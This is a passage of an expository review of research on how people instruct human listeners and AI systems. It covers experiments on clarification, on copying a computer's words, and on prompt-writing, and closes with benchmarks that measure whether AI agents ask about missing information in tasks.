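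This kind of guessing can lead listeners to override a clear instruction. Wu and Cai describe a 2015 experiment by Lev-Ari in which listeners clicked on pictures of a witch, a man on a magic carpet and Santa, and then heard "click the ferry". In the local dialect, "ferry" sounds the same as "fairy". The display showed a ferry and a mermaid, but no fairy. Listeners clicked on the mermaid more often when the speaker was non-native and had made errors while explaining the task. Some listeners passed over the exact match for a picture that fitted what they thought the speaker was likely to want.

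Expectations about the speaker affect how much listeners read into a detail. "Pick up the tall cup" suggests that there is a shorter cup, and people look at the tall one sooner when a shorter one is nearby. Grodner and Sedivy tested the effect of expectations in 2011 with two speakers. Listeners were told nothing special about one. They were told that the other had an impairment that caused language and social problems, and that speaker also called things by the wrong names and kept adding unnecessary words. With this second speaker, listeners showed no sign of drawing the inference.

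That experiment alone doesn't show whether the introduction or the speaker's behaviour made the difference. In 2021, Gardner and colleagues left out the introduction and had the speaker use too many words, too few words and wrong names. Again, they could no longer detect the inference, so the behaviour seems to be enough. However, failing to detect an effect in either experiment doesn't rule out a smaller one.

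If the manager often adds details for no reason, the assistant may stop treating "in the German records" as a restriction. That helps if the manager mentioned Germany only as an example, but if the manager has a legal reason for leaving the French records alone, the assistant will not be able to tell that this detail matters.

### When people ask and when they guess

Clark and Bangerter describe a 1983 experiment in which a student stopped people on the Stanford campus, handed them a photograph of four kinds of flower, and asked what colour "this flower" was. When one flower stood out slightly, 55 percent answered at once and the rest asked which flower he meant. When none stood out, only 15 percent answered. People were much more willing to guess when they had a reason to prefer one interpretation.

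Perhaps more surprisingly, 45 percent asked even when one flower stood out. Naming the wrong colour would have done no harm. But Sam was standing in front of them, and saying "this one?" took about a second, so the question could be worth asking even if they were fairly sure. The result doesn't mean that nearly half of people would write to a manager to ask when they were equally unsure.

The Map Task is closer to a real instruction, because followers had to act on a long series of directions. Pairs who knew each other asked for clarification more than strangers did, perhaps because they were less embarrassed about not understanding. Colman and Healey compared seven types of repair and found only this difference, which was barely statistically significant and may be due to chance. It fits the earlier finding that friends overestimate how well they understand each other, provided that friends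 also feel freer to speak up when they notice a problem.

Pairs who knew each other also drew more accurate routes. Routes were more accurate when the person giving directions restarted more often, but how often followers asked for clarification did not independently predict accuracy. However, followers probably asked most when the directions were worst, which could hide any benefit from the answers. To measure that benefit, an experimenter would have to allow questions in some dialogues and prevent them in others, as Clark and Krych came close to doing with their tapes.

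Listeners can also get more information by visibly hesitating, without asking or guessing. Clark and Krych counted 29 times when Lego builders hesitated by holding a block high above the model or keeping a hand on a block without picking it up. Each time, the director responded with more information. An assistant who stops work and looks puzzled may get the same help, but only if the manager is watching.

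Silent guesses are much harder to study than questions because a recording doesn't reveal when a listener has guessed correctly. If a Map Task follower correctly draws a line to the left of a lake, the transcript won't show whether the follower understood the directions or guessed a missing detail. These studies are therefore better evidence of how listeners ask about gaps in instructions than of what share of the gaps they ask about.

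### When questions are slow, risky or awkward

Wrong guesses did little harm in these experiments. A Lego builder who tried the wrong place could move the block in half a second, and the worst outcome in the tangram task was a card in the wrong position. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that how well people need to understand each other depends on the purpose of the conversation. Someone who has to find your house will listen to the directions more carefully than someone making small talk at a party. So an assistant may well ask more before deleting records than a matcher would before moving a card. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that people asked more when the stakes were higher in imagined situations, but the Lego and tangram studies don't show how people behave when a wrong guess could do serious harm.

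The answers were also immediate. In Cohen's study of the water pump, some pairs talked by telephone and others typed messages that appeared on both screens. Instructors on the telephone were more likely to check that their partner had found the right part before going on, because typing was slower and made it harder to interrupt at the right moment. Email is slower still, and if a reply takes a day, the joint-effort principle favours a fuller first instruction. But the Lego tapes show that people who try to put everything into one message can leave out a lot without knowing it.

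Most of the partners in the laboratory studies were students with no power over each other, but a difference in power can affect who stops to clarify. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite a 1983 study of job interviews by Ragan, in which interviewers often broke off to clarify something but applicants never did. They also note that an army private can't interrupt a commanding officer who is reprimanding him. Even between equals, a listener who says that a phrase wasn't clear may offend the speaker or look incompetent, so some pretend to understand, hoping it will become clear later. A new assistant has the same reasons to answer "will do" and hope that the customer list makes more sense once it is open.

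## Experiments on how people instruct machines

A manager instructing a new assistant can at least draw on the assistant's face, accent and job history, but a machine may offer little more than a product name. People still form a partner model of the machine, and experimenters can study that model in a way that is hard with human listeners. They write a program that gives scripted replies, then tell some participants that they are talking to a computer and others that they are talking to a person in another room. Because the partner behaves the same way with everyone, any difference between what the two groups say must come from what they believe about it.

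### Copying a computer's words

All 20 participants in *Adaptive language behavior in HCI* (Pearson, Hu and colleagues, 2006) believed that they were playing a picture game with a computer. The only difference was the start-up screen, which *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) describes in detail. One version called the program "Basic", gave a copyright date of 1987 and quoted an invented magazine review that stressed its limited features and low price. The other called it "Advanced", gave the current year and quoted an invented review that stressed its sophisticated technology and high price.

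The player and the computer then took turns naming pictures and picking out the ones the other had named. The program made no mistakes in either version. Players who had seen the "Basic" screen still repeated the computer's names for things more often and afterwards rated it as less competent.

Repeating a partner's word is the same cheap precaution that speakers take with children and non-native adults.

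A 2004 experiment by Branigan and others shows how strong the habit can be. Each object had a name that nearly everyone preferred, such as "bench", and an acceptable one that few people would choose, such as "seat". Players named an object twice in their own words, and each time saw their partner pick the right picture. Then the partner used the less common name. When players next named the object, they switched to that name in 67 percent of responses if they believed their partner was a computer, compared with 15 percent if they believed it was a person.

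Branigan and colleagues consider three reasons for copying a word. Hearing it may bring it to mind more easily, copying it may be polite, or it may seem the word most likely to be understood. If hearing the word were the whole explanation, people would copy a person and a computer equally. Politeness should lead them to copy a computer no more than a person, and probably less. Only the wish to be understood should lead them to copy a computer more than a person, and a cheap computer more than an expensive one.

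Yet these players had already seen the computer understand "bench" twice, so they had good evidence that they didn't need to switch to "seat". People seem to respond better to such evidence when the partner is human. In a related experiment, players who got no feedback copied a supposed non-native speaker more than a native one, but the difference disappeared once players saw that their partner had understood the word they had chosen themselves. Branigan and colleagues conclude that people quickly revise their beliefs about a person but keep a cautious model of a computer.

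That conclusion rests on a comparison between separate experiments. Copying also took the players almost no effort, so they had little reason to find out whether they could stop. Other habits faded faster. In a 1991 study by Brennan, people typing requests for information began with shorter messages when they thought their partner was a computer than when they thought it was a person. By the second half of the conversation, the length of their messages depended on the length of the partner's replies, regardless of what they thought the partner was.

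The sample of twenty participants was small, but the main result has held up. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments, some typed and some spoken, in which participants copied a computer's words more than a person's, and a less capable computer's words more than a capable one's. But borrowing a program's vocabulary does not help a manager who doubts that the program can merge two records.

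### Extra detail for a machine

People who doubt a machine's understanding might also tell it more. In *Linguistic alignment of redundancy usage in human-human and human-computer interaction*, Dunn and Cai (2025) tested this in three experiments, with just over 90 people in each analysis. Participants typed a description of one of four shapes so that their partner could find it. A description such as "blue square" counted as redundant if the screen showed only one square. The partner also described shapes, and either always or never included unnecessary words.

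In the first experiment, 39.6 percent of descriptions for a supposed computer were redundant, compared with 30.1 percent for a supposed person. In the second, the partner's shapes had different features from the participant's, so participants couldn't reuse the partner's adjectives. This time 39.5 percent of descriptions for the computer were redundant and 37.8 percent for the person, a borderline statistically reliable difference. In the third, the partner spoke in a natural or a robotic voice, which made no reliable difference.

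Even the first result depends on leaving out 19 people who hadn't believed what the experimenters told them about their partner. With those people included, the difference was no longer reliable. In the second experiment, including the doubters made the difference reliable. If people do explain more to a computer in this task, the effect is small and fragile.

What the partner did mattered far more than what people thought it was:

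| Experiment | Redundant descriptions when the partner always added detail | Redundant descriptions when the partner never did | Competence rating of the "person", out of 7 | Competence rating of the "computer", out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: typed | 55.7% | 16.3% | 6.71 | 6.56 |
| 2: typed, different features | 59.0% | 18.4% | 6.44 | 6.25 |
| 3: spoken | 68.1% | 15.4% | 6.64 | 6.16 |

The competence ratings make the simple explanation harder to believe. People reliably rated the computer as less competent only in the third experiment, and there they didn't give it more detail. However, people gave these ratings at the end of a very easy game, and most ratings were close to the maximum. The partner's style had a large effect in every experiment. A manager whose AI agent writes long, thorough status reports may drift into writing long, thorough instructions, whether or not the agent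 needs them.

Other studies have found that people say less to computers. Dunn and Cai cite a 2003 study by Shechtman and Horowitz, in which people used fewer words when they believed their partner was a computer rather than a person, and a 2020 study by Bannon and colleagues, in which they used fewer adjectives. The suggested reason is that a shorter phrase is easier for a computer to split into words. So a low opinion of the machine can lead people either to add "blue", to help it find the right square, or to leave the word out, to make the sentence easier for it to process.

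People adjust their voices as well. Wu and Cai describe a 2024 study in which Cohn, Barreda and colleagues recorded children and adults giving instructions to a voice assistant and to a human experimenter. Adults stretched out their speech more for the device, and children raised their pitch more. After a staged recognition failure, speakers raised their pitch further, and this was clearest in the children. In another 2024 study, by Cohn, Mengesha and colleagues, people slowed down for a voice assistant even when they only imagined the conversation.

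When a device fails to carry out a request, a person who has spent years repeating things to phone menus will probably try speaking more clearly first. This doesn't help if the device recognized every word of "move my dentist appointment" but has no access to the calendar.

### Do people still treat the machine as a poor listener?

Participants in the older experiments had good reason to expect a computer to be bad at language. Language models write fluently, and few users now think they struggle with ordinary words. Wu and Cai argue that if people copied computers because they thought computers were bad at language, people should copy them less as that belief weakens. Wu and Cai cite two recent studies in support.

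In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) analysed real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages, up to 5,000 for each. Blevins measured copying by how much more likely someone is to use a kind of word when replying to a message that contains it than in their messages overall. If 30 percent of a user's messages contain a negation such as "not", but 38 percent of their replies to messages with a negation do, the score is 0.08.

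In English, ChatGPT users scored 0.035 on common function words such as articles, pronouns and conjunctions. In two collections of conversations between people, scores ranged from 0.020 to 0.036. For nouns, ChatGPT users scored 0.141, and people talking to people scored between 0.103 and 0.132. Blevins concludes that users adapt to a language model no differently than to another person.

That seems right as a rough summary, but it depends on the comparison. ChatGPT users' scores were close to those in the human collection of everyday conversations. But they were about a third higher on nouns and more than 50% higher on function words than those in the collection of technical support chats, which are more like giving a machine a job. The topics also differed between collections, and people were not randomly assigned to their partners. The data come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and there is no record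 of what users thought those models could do.

The other study, by Li in 2025, found that people in spoken conversation copied a partner's sentence structure less when they believed the partner was artificial. The partner was the same person in both conditions, so belief must have made the difference. But sentence structure is a weak test of the older result, because the strongest evidence for extra copying concerned names for objects. In a 2003 experiment that Branigan and colleagues describe, people copied structures like "the chef handing the swimmer the jug" equally from computers and humans, unless their own sentence used the same verb. A more direct test would use a start-up screen that described a current language model as basic.

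People seem to copy a machine's words partly because they have been exposed to them, so some copying would remain even if people stopped doubting the machine's abilities. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), 496 people played a picture game with an AI partner that used one of two possible words for each thing. When they later had to choose between the two words, they picked the AI's on 63 percent of trials. They no longer had a partner to help, and their comments suggested that they hadn't copied the AI on purpose.

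In Blevins's study, ChatGPT scored 0.068 on function words, about twice as high as its users, and 0.442 on nouns, more than three times as high. When a human assistant repeats "dedupe the export" in a sentence of their own, the manager can take it as some evidence that the assistant knows what it means. The repetition is much weaker evidence when it comes from a language model that readily repeats its user's nouns. People may also like being echoed. Branigan and colleagues cite a study in which callers preferred a telephone system that matched their speaking rate over one that didn't.

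A human-sounding machine doesn't necessarily make people more considerate, either. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) had people play a naming game with a voice agent that either spoke fluently or began with "uh" and "um". When there were two similar objects, the target was always the smaller one. Sometimes the agent could see the larger one, and sometimes only the participant could. The researchers expected hesitation to remind people that the agent had its own point of view, so that they would say "small" less often when it couldn't see the larger object.

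There was no clear sign of this. People said "small" almost as often when only they could see the larger object as when both could, which is the same egocentric error that hurried speakers made with triangles. If anything, people made more of these errors with the hesitant voice, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell. The experiment had no human partner for comparison, so it can't show whether people make this error more often with machines.

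The voice did affect what people thought of the agent. Using the questionnaire by Doyle and colleagues, participants rated both versions about equally before the game. Afterwards, the fluent agent's rating for competence and dependability had fallen, while the hesitant one's had not. The agent only played recordings, and participants never learned whether it had chosen the right object, so they were judging competence with almost nothing to go on. (The paper reports 61 participants, but its two groups add up to 56.)

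A description can also change what people believe about language models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 470 people without specialist knowledge of AI. Some watched no video, and the rest watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos shared most of their content. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, including having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and a second study of 604 people nine months later had the same result.

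A five-minute video is more persuasive than a start-up screen, and the participants hadn't just watched a model contradict the video. But many of them must already have heard a good deal about ChatGPT, and their beliefs still changed. Chen and colleagues didn't ask anyone to write an instruction, so we can only guess that someone who believes a model has memory would leave out what they told it last week.

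### How people learn to use a better model

The start-up-screen experiment used the same machine under different labels. Jahani and colleagues did the reverse, giving people different systems without saying which one they had, so any adjustment people made had to be a response to what the system produced.

The experiment ran online in December 2023. Each participant saw a target picture, such as a business graphic or a photograph of a building, and wrote prompts to make an image generator reproduce it. They had 25 minutes and had to make at least ten attempts. The generator processed each prompt independently of earlier ones, but participants could see their earlier prompts and images beside the target. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top fifth. The analysis covers 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts.

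Chance decided which of three systems they used. One was DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. Another was its more capable successor, DALL-E 3. The third was DALL-E 3 with a language model, GPT-4, silently rewriting each prompt before the image generator received it. (The researchers suppressed this rewriting in the second group, though some still got through.)

To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and measured how close each was to the target using CLIP, a neural network that turns pictures into lists of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people with DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. This is a modest improvement that would be hard to notice in any one picture.

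People with the better model also wrote prompts that were 24 percent longer, and the gap widened over the ten attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the text in both groups, which suggested to the researchers that the extra words weren't padding. People with the better model were also more likely to refine a prompt than to start again.

So DALL-E 3 users had both a better model and different prompts. To separate the two, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts again on both models. This replay shows what would have happened if people had upgraded but gone on writing as before:

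| Who wrote the prompts | Change in score when run on DALL-E 2 | Change in score when run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People using DALL-E 2 | Starting point | +0.0084 |
| People using DALL-E 3 | +0.0020, not reliably different from zero | +0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on the new model accounted for 0.0084, or 51 percent, of the gain. The rest (49 percent in the abstract) came from the different prompts people wrote when using the better model.

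The best estimate is that prompts account for about half of the gain, but this is imprecise. Based on the reported significance level, a plausible range for the part due to prompts is about 0.001 to 0.015, or from a small fraction of the gain to most of it. A second experiment could easily produce a third or two-thirds.

The lower left figure in the table may be the most useful one for someone writing instructions. It shows that the added detail in prompts written for the better model brought the weaker model, DALL-E 2, almost no closer to the target picture. In most of the experiments with human listeners, extra detail was wasted only when the listener didn't need it, whereas here the model couldn't use it. The scores don't show whether DALL-E 2 failed to interpret the extra words or failed to draw what they described.

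Jahani and colleagues also report that people across the range of skill benefited from changing their prompts, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They found that weaker performers gained more from the better model, with no reliable sign that the benefit of new prompts varied with performance. But the two estimated slopes are almost identical, at −0.000059 and −0.000056, and differ mainly in that the second is less precise. The data fit a benefit that shrinks as people get better as well as they fit an even one.

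Having GPT-4 automatically rewrite people's prompts removed 58 percent of the gain from DALL-E 3 (the margin of error runs from 40 to 76 percent), leaving their scores only 0.0069 above those of the DALL-E 2 group. When the researchers read the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added details or slightly changed the meaning. The task was to copy a picture exactly, so these changes could lower scores even if they made the result more attractive.

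Hidden rewriting can also mislead users about the effects of their own changes, a problem that the 58 percent may or may not include. Someone who changes "a red door" to "a dark red door" and sees a different house can't tell that GPT-4 added the house, and may conclude that the word "dark" was a mistake. The manager would face the same difficulty if a helpful colleague rewrote every instruction before the assistant saw it. A rewriter given the user's goal might do much better, and Jahani and colleagues don't claim that automatic help always does harm.

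The experiment also bears on saved prompts. Many tutorials and company libraries offer prompts as finished products to reuse, although Jahani and colleagues cite studies in which prompts that worked with one version of a model did worse or stopped working with the next. In their own data, however, old prompts produced better results with the new model but still missed about half of the possible improvement. A user who saw the better results could easily conclude that the prompts didn't need changing.

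How far this applies to today's language models and agents is uncertain, because the experiment tested only one upgrade between two image generators, now several years old, in one short session. The direction of the effect may not carry over either. People got better results from DALL-E 3 by giving it more detail, but a model that can infer missing details, or look them up in the customer file, may need to be told less. Even the experiment's own effort formula implies, over much of its range, that a better system calls for less effort.

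The conditions for learning were also unusually good. Participants made ten attempts in about 20 minutes, with the correct answer beside them, and saw each result within moments. The manager with the customer list gets slower feedback and has no correct list to compare with the agent's version.

### Judging ability from a few results

The people in the image experiment learned how a system handled one task and then kept doing that task. A manager usually has to generalize further, from the jobs an agent has done to a job it hasn't. Work by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan suggests that this is risky, because abilities that go together in a person may not go together in a machine.

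Suppose an agent merges a batch of duplicate records perfectly, and the next job is to find customers who have moved. Perhaps nine in ten people who can do the first job can also do the second, so a manager could reasonably give a human assistant the second job after seeing the first done well. If only five in ten agents that pass the first test can do the second job, a manager who uses the human figure will be badly overconfident. Watching the agent merge a hundred more duplicates won't help, because the doubt is about how well success at the first job predicts success at the second. The manager would learn much more by testing the agent on five customers who are known to have moved.

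People's beliefs about a machine can affect how closely they check its answers. In their second study, Chen and colleagues had people use answers from a language model to look up facts. Those who had seen the video presenting language models as machines were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. Anyone who reads carefully can see a contradiction, but a neatly formatted list that is missing two thousand people may not contain one.

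Some users seem to be better than others at understanding what an AI knows and can do. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (Mikeda, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Riedl and Weidmann, which found that people with stronger theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and know, collaborated more successfully with AI and wrote prompts that led to better dialogue from the system. This fits the idea that instructing a machine well draws on the same skill as instructing a person. The finding is a correlation, however, and people with stronger theory of mind may also write more clearly or try harder.

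Dunn and Cai also measured theory of mind, by asking participants to name emotions from photographs of eyes. Theory of mind reliably affected copying in only one of their three experiments, and it never made people distinguish more sharply between a computer and a person. Almost any description would do in their task, which left little room for skill, and the emotion test wasn't very consistent. Judging a stranger's mood from a photograph may also have little to do with guessing whether a program will recognise two spellings of Müller.

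Drawing on studies of writing and generating ideas, Mikeda hypothesizes that regular use improves people's partner models of AI, because they see quickly which prompts get the response they want. Mikeda also warns that practice at getting a particular result doesn't necessarily teach people to judge whether the result is original. The same may be true of accuracy. After a few months, a manager could be very good at getting an agent to return a tidy customer list but no better at noticing that some customers are missing.

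## Tests of whether AI agents ask when instructions are incomplete

A manager who leaves something out of an instruction can still get a good customer list if the agent notices the gap and asks about it. Researchers test how often that happens by removing information from tasks that agents can already do and watching how the agents respond.

### How the tests work

Many of these tests compare an agent's success under three conditions: with the full instruction, with a reduced instruction and nobody to ask, and with the reduced instruction and a simulated user. The simulated user is a language model that plays the person who gave the instruction and answers the agent's questions.

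*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 500 real reports of problems in Python software, with details removed. One report was about a method called Header.fromstring, which failed when it received bytes instead of text. A language model, GPT-4o, shortened the report so that it mentioned only "a method" with this problem. An agent with nobody to ask has to search the code for a method that fits. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 could ask, it asked which method had failed and what input had caused the failure. GPT-4o also played the user and was told to answer only from the full report. It named the method but had no specific example to give. The agent then edits the code, and the software's own tests show whether the problem is gone.

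In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of comparison on 100 tasks that involve calling online tools. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 100 with full instructions, 47 with information removed, and 78 when it could ask about the missing information. Asking recovered 31 of the 53 lost tasks, or 58 percent. The overall success rate of 78 percent would overstate the benefit of asking, because it includes the 47 tasks that the agent solved without questions.

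Even the 58 percent is uncertain. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three attempts, which guaranteed Opus a perfect score with full instructions. Some of those successes were probably lucky, and Opus might have failed the same tasks in a second round, even with full instructions.

### Noticing the gap, asking, and using the answer

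Vijayvargiya and colleagues separately tested three steps at which an agent can fail. For the first, they gave agents a mix of full and shortened reports. In a neutral prompt, they told the agents to ask if anything was unclear, and in a stronger one, they told them that their success depended on having all the details.

| Model | Shortened reports it didn't ask about: neutral prompt | Shortened reports it didn't ask about: strong prompt | Full reports it asked about: neutral prompt | Full reports it asked about: strong prompt |
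|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Only Sonnet 4 became clearly better at both under the stronger prompt, which put more emphasis on asking questions. With that prompt, Llama went from asking in roughly half of all cases to asking in nearly all of them, and DeepSeek-V2 asked less often.

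The shortened reports had on average only about 18 percent as many words as the originals. An agent could have done well by asking whenever a report was short, so length may partly explain Sonnet 4's good result. The failures are more informative, because those agents missed an obvious difference.

For the other two steps, the prompt told the agent that the user had details it hadn't been given, and that it should ask for them. Qwen 3 Coder still didn't ask until a question stage was made compulsory. It then asked more than any other model, about six questions per task, so an inability to write questions doesn't explain its silence in the first experiment. Sonnet 4 got almost as much new information from four questions per task. It explored the code first and asked about what it couldn't find there, such as which behaviour was wrong. Llama asked vaguer questions, such as whether there were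 any known workarounds, and the simulated user often had no information to give.

When the models had to ask questions, Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its full-report score, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80 percent, DeepSeek-V2 59 percent and Llama 54 percent. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 obtained nearly the same amount of information, but Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6 percent of the tasks and Haiku 3.5 solved 26.8 percent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that using information matters as much as getting it. But the two models came equally close to their own full-report scores, which suggests a simpler explanation, that Haiku 3.5 was worse at programming even with the full report.

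Qwen is a better example of an agent not using the user's answer. The user told it which file to change, but it still searched the code for that file.

### A separate component that looks for gaps

If agents fail mainly because they don't notice missing information, a second agent that only checks for it might help. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) paired such an agent with one that wrote the code, and tested them on a reduced version of the same collection of software problems. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model for both agents, the pair solved 69.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 61.2 percent for a single agent that could also ask questions.

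A developer's blog post, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 54.8 percent of the reduced tasks without asking questions and 70.4 percent of the full ones. So the single agent recovered about 41 percent of that 15.6-point loss, and the pair about 94 percent.

The method did less well in *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on 419 underspecified programming tasks and 80 complete ones, using GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each underspecified task came with a list of the questions a good programmer should ask. On average, the method raised the share of listed questions that agents asked from 19 to 24 percent, but the share of their questions that were on the list fell from 42 to 33 percent. The agents found a few more gaps but also asked more unnecessary questions.

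Edwards and Schuster counted solved tasks, while Fang and colleagues counted how many questions from a list the agent asked, which might miss useful questions that weren't on the list. Fang and colleagues were also testing a rival method of their own. Still, GPT-5.5 with a simple prompt asked only 15 percent of the listed questions, so a method that finds gaps in instructions could do much better.

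In their own method, the agent checks whether a question matters before asking it. It imagines two plausible answers, writes programs for each, and runs them on the same inputs. If the programs behave the same way, the agent drops the question. This applies the rule that a question is worthless if no answer would change what the listener does. The method raised the share of listed questions that GPT-5.5 asked to 37 percent, and half of the questions it asked were on the list. The agent must write at least six programs to check one question, which is easier for a small coding task than for a week's work on a customer list.

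### Too many questions and too few

Pu and colleagues made 285 tasks incomplete by removing a goal, a constraint, an input (such as which file to use) or some background knowledge. The tasks came from office work at a simulated software company, coding, and the online tools described above. To check whether a removed detail mattered, they had agents try the task without it. Agents failed every time on 121 of the tasks, had mixed results on 94, and succeeded anyway on 70. This check is sensible because an instruction can look incomplete without causing any harm, although a better agent might succeed at some of the 121 tasks that these agents always failed.

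On the online-tool tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97 percent of attempts and improved its score from 42 to 74 percent. Gemini 3 Flash asked in 50 percent and improved from 44 to 65 percent. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent and improved from 69 to 91 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent and stayed at 79 percent. But asking more often didn't always bring a larger gain. On the online-tool tasks, Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73 percent of attempts and gained 32 points, as much as GPT-5.2.

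A language model then judged the agents' questions in trials where the agent had asked at least one. It found unnecessary questions in 38 percent of GPT-5.2's trials, compared with 8 to 22 percent for the other four models. It found too few questions in 31 percent of trials for Gemini 3 Flash, 27 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 25 percent each for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. These figures probably understate how often the Gemini models asked too few questions, because they exclude trials with no questions.

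The agents' most common fault was framing their questions badly, usually by packing several into one message. The judge found framing faults in 97 percent of GPT-5.2's trials. Whether asking several questions at once is a fault depends on the person answering. A manager about to go into a meeting might prefer one message with three questions to three messages.

On the coding tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question, yet its average score for partial progress was 7.0 points higher when it had the option of asking. Scores can therefore change by that much without any answers. The three other models tested on those tasks gained between 4.9 and 8.1 points on the same measure, so their gains can't safely be attributed to the answers they received. GPT-5.2's 22-point rise in solved tasks is much stronger evidence that answers helped.

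### When the answer arrives

The agents in these tests decide when to ask, so it can be hard to tell a late question from a bad one. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* separates the two by disabling questions and inserting the missing information at a chosen point, in a message that starts with a phrase such as "By the way, I should have mentioned". The researchers set each point as a percentage of the number of actions the agent usually needed with full instructions. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 84 of Pu and colleagues' variants, and added DeepSeek V3.2 for the online-tool tasks.

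| When the agent got the information | Online tools, goal missing | Online tools, input missing | Coding, goal missing | Coding, input missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% of the actions | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
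| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

The sharpest drop is in the first column. Learning the goal 10 percent of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30 percent most of the benefit had gone. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10 percent means the first or second action. The drop also comes from just 18 combinations of task and model, of which 14 succeeded when the answer came at 10 percent and 9 when it came at the next point tested. An agent that has already chosen its tools for the wrong job has to start again, whereas one that lacks only a file name may have done some useful work before it gets the answer.

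The paper's table only partly supports the claim in its abstract that information arriving after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than if they had never had it. The claim fits missing inputs in the online-tool tasks, where success was 25 percent with a very late answer and 33 percent with none. In the coding tasks, even the latest answers were better than none.

Even with full instructions, agents solved only 12 percent of the online-tool tasks chosen for testing a missing constraint. Pu and colleagues had reported full-instruction scores of 87 to 100 percent for the same three main models on the larger set that these tasks came from. Adding DeepSeek can't explain the gap, and neither can choosing harder tasks, because GPT-5.2 had solved every task in the larger set. The two studies probably ran or scored the tasks differently. Because agents solved so few of these tasks even with full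 instructions, the experiment couldn't show when it is best to mention a missing constraint in them. In the coding tasks, mentioning it earlier was somewhat better.

The researchers also let three models ask freely in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through them. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The paper describes the questions about goals as too late, but bases that judgement largely on the other kinds of task. In the office tasks, agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, and it made no visible difference when they received information about the goal.

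### Carrying on without asking

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tests agents without a simulated user. The researchers gave incomplete research questions to DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools, to see whether these agents would ask, state an assumption or carry on unaware. The instructions gave no hint that a question might be incomplete, and all three agents most often showed no sign of noticing.

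Removing the scope of a question, such as its period or place, usually made reports less relevant to what the user wanted. So did replacing a technical term with a vaguer one, such as "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". Removing a preference about the form of the answer did less harm. In every case, the sources that agents cited supported their claims about as well as before, so a reader who checked the references might not realise that the report answered a broader question.

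In three of four comparisons, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed anything missing. This doesn't show that stating an assumption did harm, because agents may have noticed mainly the larger gaps in their instructions. Stated assumptions also help mainly after a user reads them and replies, which didn't happen in these comparisons.

An agent can also fail to notice a gap and still get the right result. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes 28 tasks in which an agent sees images from a user's point of view and has to find an item on a website from a request that fits more than one. The researchers examined 78 successful runs by models they label Terra, Gemini, Doubao and DeepSeek. In 69 of them, the agent picked the right item while at least two were still possible.

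In *EA-Bench*, Xu, Wan and Zhao (2026) found something similar in office tasks with missing, irrelevant or contradictory information. Across nine models, 22.7 percent of the successes on the easier tasks rested on something the agent hadn't confirmed. Some of these agents should have read a relevant file rather than asked the user. Success alone is evidently a poor sign that an agent understood the task. A manager who gets one good list from an unconfirmed assumption may give the agent a shorter instruction next time.

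### Newer models

Many of the scores so far come from models that have since been replaced. The tests published in October and November 2026 include some of the newer models, and the results are mixed.

*NFTBench* (2026) tests agents on work with NFTs, which are digital records of ownership. Some tasks are possible, some are impossible, and some require the agent to ask a question first. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash each succeeded on 194 of the 213 tasks, but Opus succeeded on 11 of the 13 that required a question, and DeepSeek on only 6. An overall score does not show this difference because so few tasks required a question. On the artificial tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 88 percent of the possible ones and GPT-6 Luna solved 83 percent, but each handled only 3 of the 10 that required a question.

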